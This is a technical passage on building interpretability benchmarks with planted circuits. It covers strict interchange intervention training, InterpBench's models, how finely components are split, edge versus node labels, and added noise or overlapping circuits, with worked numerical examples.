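The alignment map assigns the whole calculation to $n_1$. The other two nodes cancel, so the model is always correct. Patching $n_1$ from an input $s$ gives $(3s + 2) + x - x = 3s + 2$, as in the high-level model, so the IIT loss is zero. But patching $n_2$ gives $(3x + 2) + s - x$, which differs from the correct answer by $s - x$. The table shows the results for $x = 1$ and $s = 4$.

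| Nodes patched from $s$ | Model's output | Output under the planned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 |
| $n_1$ | 14 | 14 |
| $n_2$ | 8 | 5 |
| $n_3$ | 2 | 5 |
| $n_2$ and $n_3$ | 5 | 5 |

This model would be a poor test of a localisation method. ACDC, for example, would keep the connection from $n_2$ because cutting it would change the output a lot. The answer key lists only $n_1$, so ACDC's score would drop for reporting a real effect. Gupta and colleagues found off-circuit effects of this kind in the transformers they trained with IIT alone.

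### The strictness loss

Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), adds a loss for patching off-circuit components. If $U$ is such a component and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$, the strictness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, s, U)\Big).$$

The target is the ordinary answer for $b$ because patching a component outside the circuit should make no difference. In the three-node model, with squared error, patching $n_2$ or $n_3$ gives a loss of $(s - x)^2$, which is 9 for the numbers in the table. Gradient descent can remove this loss by making $n_2$ and $n_3$ stop varying with $x$.

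The strictness loss can be zero even when off-circuit nodes output nonzero constants. If $n_1 = 3x$, $n_2 = 2$ and $n_3 = 0$, the output is still $3x + 2$. Patching $n_2$ replaces 2 with 2, so the strictness loss is zero, and patching $n_1$ gives $3s + 2$, so the IIT loss is also zero. But $n_2$, which is off-circuit, supplies part of the answer, so replacing its output with zero would make the answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that off-circuit components can contribute constants, and that the loss makes these components constant only on inputs like those in training, so their outputs may vary on other inputs.

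SIIT also includes a behaviour loss, which compares the model's output on $b$, with nothing patched, to the correct answer. Without this loss, the model could become good at handling interventions but worse at the task.

For each pair of inputs, the original SIIT algorithm does the following:

1. It picks a high-level node at random, patches it in the high-level model and patches the aligned components in the transformer. It multiplies the IIT loss by a weight and updates the transformer.
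2. It picks one off-circuit component at random, patches it and compares the output with the correct answer for $b$. It multiplies this strictness loss by its own weight and updates the transformer again.
3. It runs the transformer on $b$ without any intervention, multiplies the behaviour loss by a third weight and makes another update.

Gupta and colleagues set the IIT and behaviour weights to 1 and chose a strictness weight between 0.4 and 10 for each task. They trained in batches of 512 with the Adam optimiser and a fixed learning rate of 0.001. Adam adjusts the size of each step using running averages of recent gradients and their squares. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how quickly older gradients lose influence on these averages, and they kept the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999.

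Training stopped when the model reached 100% on validation inputs for both IIA and strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), the share of interventions on off-circuit components that leave the transformer's output unchanged. Both measures are needed because the three-node example has perfect IIA but would fail on SIIA.

The training sets contained 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, depending on the task, and the validation sets were a fifth of that size. Even 4,000 validation inputs form 16 million ordered pairs, and each pair allows an intervention on every component, so in practice a score of 100% means that no error appeared in a sample of these interventions. For most tasks, the correct outputs came from the Tracr-compiled model. The loss was cross-entropy for tasks with discrete answers and mean squared error for tasks with numerical ones. Training usually took 1 to 8 hours per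 model on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, so an academic group can train dozens of them.

### How InterpBench puts SIIT to use

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to train the transformers in InterpBench. For all but the IOI models, the high-level model is a Tracr-compiled transformer, and the low-level model is a new transformer that learns the same circuit by gradient descent.

The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while compiled ones usually have one or two. The extra heads let the builder leave some components outside the circuit. Each head has half the internal dimension of a compiled head. The width of the residual stream is the head dimension times the number of heads, and the MLPs are four times as wide as the stream. The alignment map sends each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer, and each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

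A two-layer transformer with four heads per layer has ten components, and the `frac_prevs` circuit still uses only two of them. A random choice of two components is right one time in 45, compared with one in six in the compiled model. The heads outside the circuit also have trained, non-zero weights, so a researcher cannot rule them out by looking for zeros.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated localisation methods on 16 main models built from RASP programs and one model for IOI. Of the 16 RASP tasks, 14 have discrete answers and two have numerical answers. The discrete tasks include removing consecutive duplicates from a list and labelling each token as rare, common or frequent. The collection later grew to 86 models. According to the paper, GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, 59 came from TracrBench and the remaining model is for IOI. Tan and colleagues instead count 84 models from RASP programs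 and two versions of IOI.

The IOI model shows how to plant a circuit that RASP cannot express. Gupta and colleagues coded a simplified version of the published circuit by hand and used it as the high-level model. It has three main nodes:

- a duplicate token head, which outputs the position where a repeated token first appeared, or −1 if nothing repeats;
- an S-inhibition head, which passes on the token that the last node should suppress;
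- a name mover head, which raises the logits of all names except the suppressed one.

The transformer has 6 layers, each with 4 heads of 16 dimensions, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The alignment map assigns each high-level node to a whole layer, which makes training easier to set up but leaves the individual heads inside a layer unlabelled. Unlike the other models, this one is trained with the IIT and strictness losses only on the last token, where the name should appear, and with ordinary next-token prediction on the rest of the sentence. The IIT and strictness losses have ten times the weight of the next-token loss.

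Because each RASP program states what every step does, researchers can use InterpBench to test more than localisation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses it to test whether language models can explain the role of each component in a circuit. The resulting benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 annotated components, an average of about two per circuit, so most of the planted circuits are tiny by that measure.

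When Tan and colleagues prepared the collection for training their own localisation method, they found that 48 models had the same circuit as one of 8 others, so the 84 models contain at most 36 different circuits. This is less surprising given the tasks, since a single MLP can act as a lookup table for squaring, cubing, halving or taking the sine of each element. An average score over all the models therefore gives a few simple circuits a great deal of weight. Tan and colleagues also excluded one model because the released version was defective.

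### Changes to the training procedure

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, changed SIIT while trying to plant several circuits in one transformer. They were uneasy about its three separate updates because each moves the weights towards a minimum of a different loss, and training as a whole does not reduce any single quantity. Gupta and colleagues had found that adding the three weighted losses together and making one update worked less well, and Anders and Garriga-Alonso found the same with Adam's usual settings.

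They suspected that the optimiser's memory caused the problem. Adam's average of squared gradients reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates when $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and roughly the last 10 when $\beta_2 = 0.9$. Separate updates might have helped by giving the optimiser time to recover between steps on the same loss, in which case a shorter memory should also help. When they lowered $\beta_2$ to 0.9 and left $\beta_1$ at 0.9, the joint update converged. The result fits their explanation but does not rule out other reasons why a lower $\beta_2$ might suit this loss.

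They also changed how SIIT chooses which off-circuit components to patch. The original algorithm patches one at a time, so all the others carry correct information about the base input. Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculated that this could let a model learn backup behaviour. Several off-circuit heads might compute the same quantity, and a later MLP might compare their outputs and ignore the one that differs. Patching any single head would then have no effect on the strictness loss.

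For example, suppose the planned circuit is a single MLP that doubles the number at each position. Two off-circuit heads copy that number, so the MLP receives it three times, once from the token's embedding and once from each head. If the MLP doubles whichever value appears at least twice, patching either head alone changes nothing, and the strictness, IIT and behaviour losses are all zero. But patching both heads with activations from the same source input gives the MLP two copies of the source's number, so it doubles the wrong number. The planted circuit would therefore fail a faithfulness test that patches everything outside it at once, despite the zero training losses.

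To discourage this, Anders and Garriga-Alonso patch a random subset of the off-circuit components, including each with a probability of 50%. In the doubling example, both heads are in the subset a quarter of the time, so the strictness loss now penalises the backup. Random subsets also still detect the fault in the $3x + 2$ model. Always patching every off-circuit component together would miss it, because the changes to $n_2$ and $n_3$ cancel, but half of the random subsets contain exactly one of them.

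The remaining changes are smaller. The learning rate falls steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002 during training. The behaviour and strictness weights are both 0.4, while the IIT weight stays at 1. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reasoned that the behaviour and strictness losses both reward the correct answer for $b$, so together they should not outweigh the IIT loss, which they considered the hardest to satisfy. They also made the stopping rule more demanding. The earlier code calculated IIA for one node in each validation batch, while theirs averages it over every node in the alignment map, so a model can reach 100% only if every node does.

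Gupta and colleagues adopted the joint update, the lower $\beta_2$, the random subsets and the falling learning rate for the 69 models they added to the main collection. They report that the joint update made training more stable. They also tried other loss weights and up to 3,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Some of these later models finished just short of the original target of 100%, with the lowest listed scores being 99.90% for IIA and 99.62% for SIIA. Shortfalls this small hardly matter for the answer key if the errors are scattered, but a builder should check that the errors do not come from a single component.

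### How often training fails

A collection of finished models contains only the attempts that worked, but Gupta and colleagues also tested how the strictness weight affects whether training succeeds. They varied it on four tasks, training for at most 10 epochs and keeping the other two weights at 1. A strictness weight of 0.5 gave the best results on average. Lower values reduced SIIA and higher values reduced IIA, so choosing the weight involves a trade-off between the two. Setting it too low did more damage, reducing the test measures by up to 20%, compared with up to 10% when it was too high.

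No single strictness weight suits every task. Fifteen of the 16 main models have weights between 0.4 and 1, but the one for `frac_prevs` has a weight of 10. The random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters, also affects the results. In experiments on seven tasks that varied the strictness weight and the seed, the standard deviation averaged about 8 percentage points for SIIA, 9 for IIA and 7 for ordinary accuracy. Some tasks gave nearly the same result every time, while others varied widely. A builder whose model fails should therefore try other seeds and strictness weights before giving up on the program.

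Tan and colleagues give the clearest figures for how many programs produce a usable model. In 2026 they applied InterpBench's SIIT procedure to 30 candidate programs from TracrBench. One program did not compile within their time limit. For each of the other 29, they loaded the trained transformer from its saved weights and checked whether it reproduced the program's outputs on new inputs. Eight of the 29 transformers passed.

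This check concerns ordinary behaviour, with nothing patched, so the 21 models had not even learned the task reliably. The choice of programs may be part of the reason. InterpBench already included nearly half of the programs in TracrBench, and if Tan and colleagues drew their candidates from the rest, they may have started with the harder ones. More tuning for each task might also have made some of the failed models pass. Still, at the same success rate, a builder would need about 60 programs to obtain 16 models. At 1 to 8 hours per attempt, training them would take 60 to 480 hours on one graphics card. That amount of computing is manageable, and writing and checking 60 suitable programs may well be more work.

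Sun and Toneva (2026) had more success with a narrower aim in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six RASP programs for one task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count its elements. Sun and Toneva then used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to produce 100 transformers for each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

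Accuracy alone does not show that a transformer follows its program, as the "A and B" network demonstrates. Sun and Toneva have other evidence that the programs affected the models' internal workings. They measured how well a linear transformation mapped one model's internal activations onto another's, and used this to score the similarity of two programs from 0 to 1. The four sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and only 0.01 with the counting programs. Models that gave the same answers differed internally in the way their programs would suggest. For testing localisation methods, this approach offers many versions of one circuit, which would help to show whether a method's score depends on the circuit or on chance differences between training runs.

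Failed training also affects which circuits end up in a benchmark. If a builder discards every program that does not train, the remaining programs are those that gradient descent can learn under SIIT's constraints, and they are probably simpler than the original selection. The eight models that Tan and colleagues kept are not very varied, since five belong to a single group of tasks that the researchers had linked by similarities in their programs or circuits. A builder who wants a range of circuits should record which programs failed and spend the extra seeds and tuning on the kinds of circuit that would otherwise be missing.

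## Choosing the size of the components

Before training, the builder has to decide what counts as one component, because the alignment map and the answer key both depend on it. A component can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single direction in the residual stream. Smaller components make the test more informative, but they make the graph larger and require more control over the model. An answer key is reliable only down to the size of the parts that the builder controlled when planting the circuit. Compilation controls every weight, but SIIT patches whole heads and MLPs, and gradient descent determines how they work inside, so a SIIT answer key is reliable only down to whole heads and MLPs.

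### Whole layers, heads and MLPs

InterpBench's IOI model uses the largest components, since Gupta and colleagues assigned each of its three main nodes to a whole layer, out of six in total. A method succeeds on this model if it finds those three layers. If it returns a single head from one of them, researchers can't check whether that head is correct, because training patched the layer as a unit and the computation could be divided among its parts in any way. Researchers can test almost any method at this level by grouping its output by layer, but the test is easy, because a random choice of three layers is correct one time in 20.

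Most tests use heads and MLPs as the components, so a correct answer is the set of heads and MLPs that carry out the steps of the program. ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and both versions of Subnetwork Probing can all produce such a set.

In the models built from RASP programs, choosing a head at random within each layer should not make training harder, because the heads in a layer read the same stream and their outputs are summed, so two heads can swap places without changing what the model computes. The random choice also stops a method from scoring well because it favours the first head in every layer, for example. The map does not randomise depth, so a method that favours certain layers could still benefit. A step in the second layer of the compiled model stays in the second layer of the trained one, and each layer has only one MLP to choose from.

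Even in a compiled model, one component may perform more than one step, because Lindner and colleagues' compiler merges parallel MLP operations. A key that lists whole MLPs cannot show whether a method found all of an MLP's steps or only one.

### The three inputs of a head

An attention head reads the residual stream in three ways. If $W_O^i$ is the matrix through which an earlier component $i$ writes to the stream, Tan and colleagues describe its connections to head $j$ with three products:

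$$W_Q^{j} W_O^{i}, \qquad W_K^{j} W_O^{i}, \qquad W_V^{j} W_O^{i}.$$

When an attention head's query, key and value inputs are separate nodes, a correct answer has to show whether the head copies the information it receives or uses it to compute its attention weights.

The builder of a Tracr model knows how each attention head does its job, because the program determines each set of weights. Gupta and colleagues point out that SIIT training constrains only the head as a whole, so the head can do its job through its attention pattern, what it copies, or a mixture of both, and the builder doesn't know which.

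They therefore score all methods at head level, although the methods treat each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The edge labels come from the compiled circuit. The alignment map transfers the circuit's edges to the trained model, and the evaluation code then merges each head's three inputs into one connection. The code merges the method's output in the same way, using what Tan and colleagues call the head-promotion rule, which counts a connection to a head as found if the method selects any of the head's three inputs.

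This rule can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The compiled `frac_prevs` model, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", has a circuit of five edges. Suppose a method returns the four edges in the last column below.

| Edge | In the circuit | Returned by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding to first MLP | yes | yes |
| First MLP to the head's query | no | yes |
| First MLP to the head's value | yes | no |
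| Position embedding to the head's query | yes | no |
| Position embedding to the head's key | yes | no |
| Position embedding to the head's value | no | yes |
| Head to output | yes | yes |

After merging, the answer key contains four connections: token embedding to MLP, MLP to head, position embedding to head, and head to output. The method returned exactly these four, so its answer is perfect at head level. At input level, only two of its four edges are correct, and it missed three of the five edges in the circuit. Its edges also describe a different algorithm, in which the "x" information determines where the head attends and the head copies positions. In the real circuit, positions determine where the head attends, and it copies whether each token is "x".

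Merging a head's inputs into one component is justified on an SIIT model, because nobody knows which inputs the trained head uses. The builder of a compiled model does know, and merging discards that information, so the builder should also report the input-level result.

Tan and colleagues had to deal with the missing labels when they used known answer keys to train a graph neural network, a network that takes graphs as input, to predict circuit edges. They compared two rules for using the labels. The "separate" rule gives each query, key and value input the label of the merged connection, even though the head may need only one of them. The "pooled" rule compares only the highest of the three predicted scores with that label. The pooled rule gave a higher edge AUROC in cross-validation in 18 of 23 comparisons between otherwise matching set-ups, and tied in two. Incorrect labels on individual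 inputs may have hurt the separate rule, but some of the pooled rule's advantage could also come from its similarity to the way the evaluation merges edges.

### Neurons, directions and token positions

A circuit made of whole heads and MLPs can include many neurons that do nothing for the task. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) learned masks for attention blocks, MLPs, heads and neurons simultaneously. For IOI in GPT-2 small, their circuit left out half of the MLPs, 76% of the heads and 85% of the neurons inside the attention layers, and still ranked the correct name above the wrong one 95.8% of the time. Edge Pruning's circuit left out 43% of the heads and no MLPs, and its accuracy was 95.2%. But the smaller circuit matched the full model's predictions less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.466 compared with 0.169 for Edge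 Pruning's.

These results show that the model can do the task without the missing neurons, but it may still use them when they are present. A planted circuit with neuron labels could test whether it does. Such labels currently come from compiled models, and earlier studies used them to check neuron masks and a version of ACDC. SIIT could also provide them if the alignment map assigned high-level nodes to groups of neurons, but InterpBench's models have labels only for whole MLPs and heads.

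Neuron labels would also help to test methods that do not intervene on the model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fits a sparse regression to recorded activations and infers the connections between neurons from it. Once the activations are available, the regression needs no more compute for a longer prompt, whereas EAP-IG does. But the activations of two neurons can be correlated without either neuron affecting the other. A compiled circuit would show how often the regression infers a connection from such a correlation alone.

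Single dimensions of the residual stream make poor components outside compiled models. In a Tracr model, each dimension has a name, such as `is_x`. In a trained model without layer normalisation, such as those in InterpBench, a builder could rotate the stream and compensate in every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The model would compute the same function, but its information would be spread over different dimensions, so a label on "dimension 7" would be wrong even though the algorithm had not changed.

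A subspace (a direction or set of directions in the activations) avoids this problem because it rotates with the stream. A correct answer at this level identifies the subspace that holds a particular variable. Gupta and colleagues suggest training SIIT models with subspaces as the components, which would allow tests of distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that carry a chosen high-level variable. Sparse autoencoders learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on InterpBench because each of its models performs a single task and has too few features.

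Lindner and colleagues' compressed Tracr models come close to providing a subspace answer key. To shrink the residual stream from $D$ dimensions to $d$, they train a matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns and freeze all the other weights. Components write to the smaller stream through $W$ and read from it through $W^\top$, so each row of $W$ is the direction in which the compressed model stores one of the original dimensions. The builder still has to check which variables survive, because compression drops features that the task does not need and makes the less important ones overlap. The score also has to measure how close the method's subspace is to the planted one, because there is no finite list of subspaces to classify as inside or outside the circuit.

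A builder can also divide components of any of these sizes by token position. A head may be useful at only one position. In the hand-found IOI circuit, for example, the name movers act at the last position. If every position has its own nodes, a correct answer must include where each component acts as well as which components act. Position labels add little for a program like `frac_prevs`, because RASP operations run at every position and the program gives an answer at each one. They are more useful for IOI, where only the prediction at the end counts. But comparing positions across prompts requires every prompt to have the same kind of word in the same place, which limits the choice of prompts.

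### How large the graphs become

The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, as Haider and colleagues note, so dividing components more finely quickly increases the computation needed. The table gives the number of edges in two models, calculated with one input node and one output node. The last row includes only connections between MLP neurons in different layers.

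| Components | InterpBench's IOI model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 28 | 91 |
| Attention blocks and MLPs | 91 | 325 |
| Heads and MLPs | 460 | 11,611 |
| Separate query, key and value inputs, and MLPs | 1,108 | 32,491 |
| MLP neurons | 983,040 | about 623 million |

The figure of 32,491 matches the graph of about 32,000 edges that Conmy and colleagues searched with ACDC. Giving each position its own nodes would multiply this number by the prompt length, to almost half a million edges for 15 tokens, not counting the links between positions inside each head. For a large model, ACDC is practical only near the top of this table. EAP can go further down the table, but storing a score for every pair of neurons eventually becomes a problem. Tan and colleagues say that a neuron-level graph can exceed billions of edges even for a relatively small language model.

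The planted models in use today have much smaller graphs. In their 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues set aside 16 models for the final evaluation. The table gives the sizes of these models' graphs and circuits, with circuit sizes measured before the evaluation code merges any edges.

| | Smallest | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the graph | 38 | 56 | 128 |
| Edges in the graph | 110 | 262 | 1,520 |
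| Nodes in the circuit | 4 | 16 | 43 |
| Edges in the circuit | 2 | 18 | 66 |

The node counts make the models look larger than they are. Each head counts as four nodes (query, key, value and output), each MLP as two (input and output), and the model's input and output as one each. A transformer with two layers and four heads per layer therefore has $8 \times 4 + 2 \times 2 + 2 = 38$ nodes. The same calculation gives 56 nodes for three layers and 128 for seven, and the edge counts are also consistent with this breakdown. Merging each head's query, key and value inputs would reduce the edge counts from 110, 262 and 1,520 to 54, 118 and 624.

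A circuit with four nodes and two edges can be as simple as a single MLP between the input and the output. The largest of these circuits has 66 edges, compared with 1,041 in the IOI circuit, found by hand, that Conmy and colleagues used. The 25 models that Tan and colleagues used for training and tuning are smaller, with at most 262 edges in the graph and 27 in the circuit.

### Training on nodes and scoring on edges

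SIIT patches nodes, but researchers usually score methods on edges. Knowing which nodes are in a circuit does not tell us which edges are. The usual scoring rule for node-wise Subnetwork Probing, which counts every edge between two kept nodes as found, can give credit for edges outside the circuit. Suppose the planted circuit is a chain in which A feeds B and B feeds C. A method that finds all three nodes also gets credit for the edge from A to C, which is not in the circuit. The problem is worse for longer chains. A chain of five components has four edges, but this rule counts ten.

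Such extra edges can matter a lot in natural models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each circuit was evaluated twice, once with only the edges that ACDC had selected and once with every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one selected edge. Keeping the additional edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore do well in a test of its nodes even if its selected edges alone cannot do the task.

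Below, we use constructed examples rather than experimental results to analyse whether patching nodes during training is enough to make the edge labels of a planted circuit true.

In the chain, let A output the input number $x$, B double A's output, and C add 1 to B's output, so that the answer is $2x + 1$. Because A's output stays in the residual stream, C can also read it directly. Training might therefore produce another model, in which C adds A's output, half of B's output and 1. This model also computes $x + x + 1 = 2x + 1$. The table compares the two models when the base input is 1 and the source input is 4.

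| Activation taken from the source input | Planned chain | Model with a direct path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A's output | 9 | 9 |
| B's output | 9 | 6 |
| A's and B's outputs together | 9 | 9 |
| A's output, but only on the edge to C | 3 | 6 |

Patching B reveals the direct path, whereas patching A does not, because A's new value reaches C by both routes. When B is patched, C receives A's value from one input and B's value from the other, and the IIT loss penalises the answer of 6 because the high-level model gives 9. If C gives the planned answer for every such combination, its output cannot depend on A once B's value is fixed. Cutting the edge from A to C would then change nothing, so the label "outside the circuit" is correct. In a simple chain, node interventions are therefore enough to determine which edges are in the circuit.

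They are not enough if the alignment map assigns A and B to the same high-level node. Training then always patches A and B together, and both models give 9. This could happen if the map matches each high-level node to a whole layer, and A is a head and B is the MLP in the same layer. The builder should merge A and B in the answer key, so that a method is not penalised for a route that training never determined.

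A circuit with two parallel routes can also leave an edge unsettled, even when every component has its own high-level node. Suppose A outputs $x$, B and D each copy A's output, and C adds the two copies to give $2x$. The planned circuit has no direct edge from A to C. With $a$, $b$ and $d$ as the outputs of A, B and D, C might instead compute

$$b + d + (a - b)(a - d).$$

The product is zero in an ordinary run because all three values are equal. It is also zero after patching A, which changes all three values together, and after patching B or D alone, which leaves one bracket at zero. Every intervention on a single node therefore gives the planned answer, and the IIT loss is zero.

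The direct edge from A to C is nevertheless active. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, patching only that edge gives $1 + 1 + 3 \times 3 = 11$ instead of the planned 2. ACDC would be right to keep the edge, but this would be a mistake according to the answer key. Gradient descent may rarely learn this exact formula, but trained models can respond to unusual combinations of activations. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when other heads fail.

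SIIT would not detect this fault, because it patches one high-level node at a time. The random subsets that Anders and Garriga-Alonso introduced apply only to off-circuit components. Patching B and D together would reveal the fault, since the model would output $4 + 4 + 9 = 17$ instead of 8. A builder who plants a circuit with parallel routes should therefore sometimes patch several high-level nodes in the same training step.

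## Adding noise, spare components and overlapping circuits

A planted circuit is easy to find when the rest of the model is idle, so a realistic test needs other activity around it. "Noise" can mean any of this activity: spare components that should do nothing, components that add a constant, random errors in weights or activations, variables that share directions, and circuits for other tasks. The corrupted inputs also matter because they determine how much of a model's activity a localisation method can detect. Each of these factors causes different mistakes, so a builder should vary and report them separately.

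### Spare components

The IOI circuit found by hand uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so a method that agreed with it would have to reject the other 118. Spare heads in a planted model represent these unused heads, and each one is another head that a method could wrongly include in the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues created InterpBench's spare heads by allowing up to four heads per layer and choosing at random which ones carry the circuit. They also halved each head's internal dimension, which affects the circuit itself. Tracr uses one direction for each value of a categorical variable, so a compiled head that copies a variable with eight values needs eight dimensions. A trained head with only four dimensions has to store those values more compactly, as heads in natural models probably do.

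ACDC generally did better on compiled models than on SIIT models. Its edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model in all but five tasks. But SIIT also replaces all the weights, so this comparison does not show how much of the difficulty comes from spare heads.

Idle components can even raise a method's score. Suppose a method ranks the 10 edges of a circuit against 10 misleading edges no better than chance, so its edge AUROC is 0.5. The builder then adds idle heads with 90 edges, and the method ranks all of them below the other 20. The AUROC rises to $(10 \times 0.5 + 90 \times 1)/100 = 0.95$, although the method still cannot separate the circuit from the misleading edges.

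A spare component is harder to reject if it is active but irrelevant. For example, a head could compute the same intermediate value as the circuit but write it in a direction that no later component reads. Intervening on this head doesn't change the model's output, so ACDC can discard it. A method that infers connections from correlated activations, such as the sparse regression of Yin and colleagues, might include it.

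### Constant contributions

Interchange interventions cannot detect off-circuit components that output a constant, as the $3x + 2$ example showed. Mean ablation cannot detect them either, and EAP gives their edges a score of zero because their clean and corrupted outputs are the same. Only zero ablation removes the constant, so only methods that use zero ablation are likely to include such a component in the circuit by mistake.

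This represents a natural model in which later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. Zeroing some off-circuit components in Gupta and colleagues' models changes the output, so those models contain such constants.

A builder can add two spare heads to the same layer that output constants $c$ and $-c$, with $c$ of any chosen size. Their sum is zero, so later components receive the same input as before, but zeroing one head shifts that input by $c$ or $-c$. Whether the head belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation, so the builder should state in the answer key which ablation defines the circuit.

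### Random errors

Random changes to the weights create weak connections between components that the program keeps separate. Natural training probably leaves similar connections, because gradient descent is unlikely to remove one that barely affects the loss. A localisation method has to distinguish these connections from weak but genuine parts of the circuit.

Compiled models tolerate very little weight noise. In the `frac_prevs` example, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", the second token's attention scores are 100 for itself and 100 for the first token. The head gives each a weight of 1/2 and outputs the correct answer, 0.5. If noise raises the first score by 1%, to 101, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27 and the model outputs 0.73, which is wrong, even though its circuit is no harder to find. A builder who adds weight noise therefore has to check that the model still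 carries out the planned algorithm.

Noise in the activations makes measured effects less precise if the builder draws new random numbers for each run. A trained transformer normally produces the same activations whenever it runs on the same input, so this noise stands for differences between prompts that are unrelated to the task. If an edge's measured effect has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across independent prompt pairs, the average over $N$ pairs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a true effect of 0.05, the standard error is as large as the effect for 100 pairs and falls to 0.01 for 2,500 pairs.

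Activation noise therefore mostly tests whether a method uses enough prompts. ACDC is especially sensitive to this noise, because an edge it deletes by mistake stays deleted and affects every later comparison.

### Variables that share directions

In the Tracr models that Lindner and colleagues compressed with a learned matrix $W$, variables share directions. If $w_i$ is the row of $W$ for original dimension $i$, a component that reads that dimension receives

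$$\hat{x}_i = \|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the value in dimension $j$. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ have length 1 and are 80° apart, the component receives $x_i$ plus 17% of $x_j$.

This interference creates edges that are not in the program. The component that writes $x_j$ now affects one that should read only $x_i$, and a localisation method has to determine whether the effect matters. Natural models have the same problem if they store features in superposition.

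Lindner and colleagues trained $W$ to minimise the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_W(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{layer}} = \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\big)^2.$$

$f$ and $\hat{f}_W$ are the outputs of the compiled and compressed models, and $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_{W,i}$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in each. The first loss preserves the answer and the second preserves the intermediate steps. Training for 300,000 steps took only one to four hours on two processor cores.

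Lindner and colleagues reduced the `frac_prevs` model's stream from 14 dimensions to six with essentially no loss of performance, but results got worse with fewer than six. In an eight-dimensional version, the input direction for "x", the variable `is_x` and the output `frac_prevs` mostly had separate dimensions, although the "x" direction and `is_x` overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. The directions for the other letters had disappeared, since the program does not need them. The position directions overlapped with one another, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation, did not preserve the variables the program needs in this way.

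Compression worked less well on `sort_unique`, a program that computes each token's position in the sorted list and then moves the token there. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The outputs differed because the compiled model has a separate direction for each possible target position, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a number along a single direction.

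An answer key for whole heads and MLPs might still be correct for this model, but one that lists a direction for each position would be wrong. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth. They suggest more flexible versions, such as using a different matrix for each layer or training the other weights too. These might be more realistic, but they would let the model depart further from the program.

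Compression also leaves much of the model unrealistic. The frozen weights come from hand-written rules, and every layer uses the same $W$. Gupta and colleagues point out that components made entirely of zeros remain in the model, so compression hides the variables without adding any active spare components.

### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs one task, but a language model reuses many of its components across tasks. In 2024, Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to reproduce this overlap by training transformers in which several known circuits share an MLP. They wanted the MLP's neurons to become polysemantic, meaning that each is active for unrelated kinds of input.

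They designed circuits by hand for four tasks:

- **Balanced parentheses:** decide whether the string so far is balanced. Counting "(" as +1 and ")" as −1, the running total must end at zero (the elevation test) and never fall below zero (the horizon test).
- **Left greater:** decide whether there are more left parentheses than right ones.
- **Duplicate remover:** blank out a letter that repeats the one before it, so that "a a b c c a" becomes "a _ b c _ a".
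- **Unique extractor:** blank out any letter that has appeared before, so that "a a b c c a b c" becomes "a _ b c _ _ _ _".

They first trained each circuit into its own transformer to check that a transformer could learn it. Anders published the weights of these tiny single-task models in a repository called *polysemantic-benchmarks*. The left-greater model's file is 10.8 kB, enough for about 2,700 numbers at 32 bits each, and the unique-extractor model's file is 161 kB, enough for about 40,000.

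To combine tasks, Anders and Garriga-Alonso put a task label at the start of every input and assigned an otherwise unused attention head to read it. The label is necessary because the tasks reuse token numbers, so that in their example token 2 means "(" in one task and "a" in another. The combined transformer is as deep and wide as the largest of the single-task models. The circuits can share MLPs but not attention heads.

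The combined high-level model runs every task's program on each input and uses the label to select the output. If several programs use the same MLP, an interchange intervention on that MLP replaces their values together. Gradient descent then trains the transformer with SIIT, using the modified procedure that Anders and Garriga-Alonso developed.

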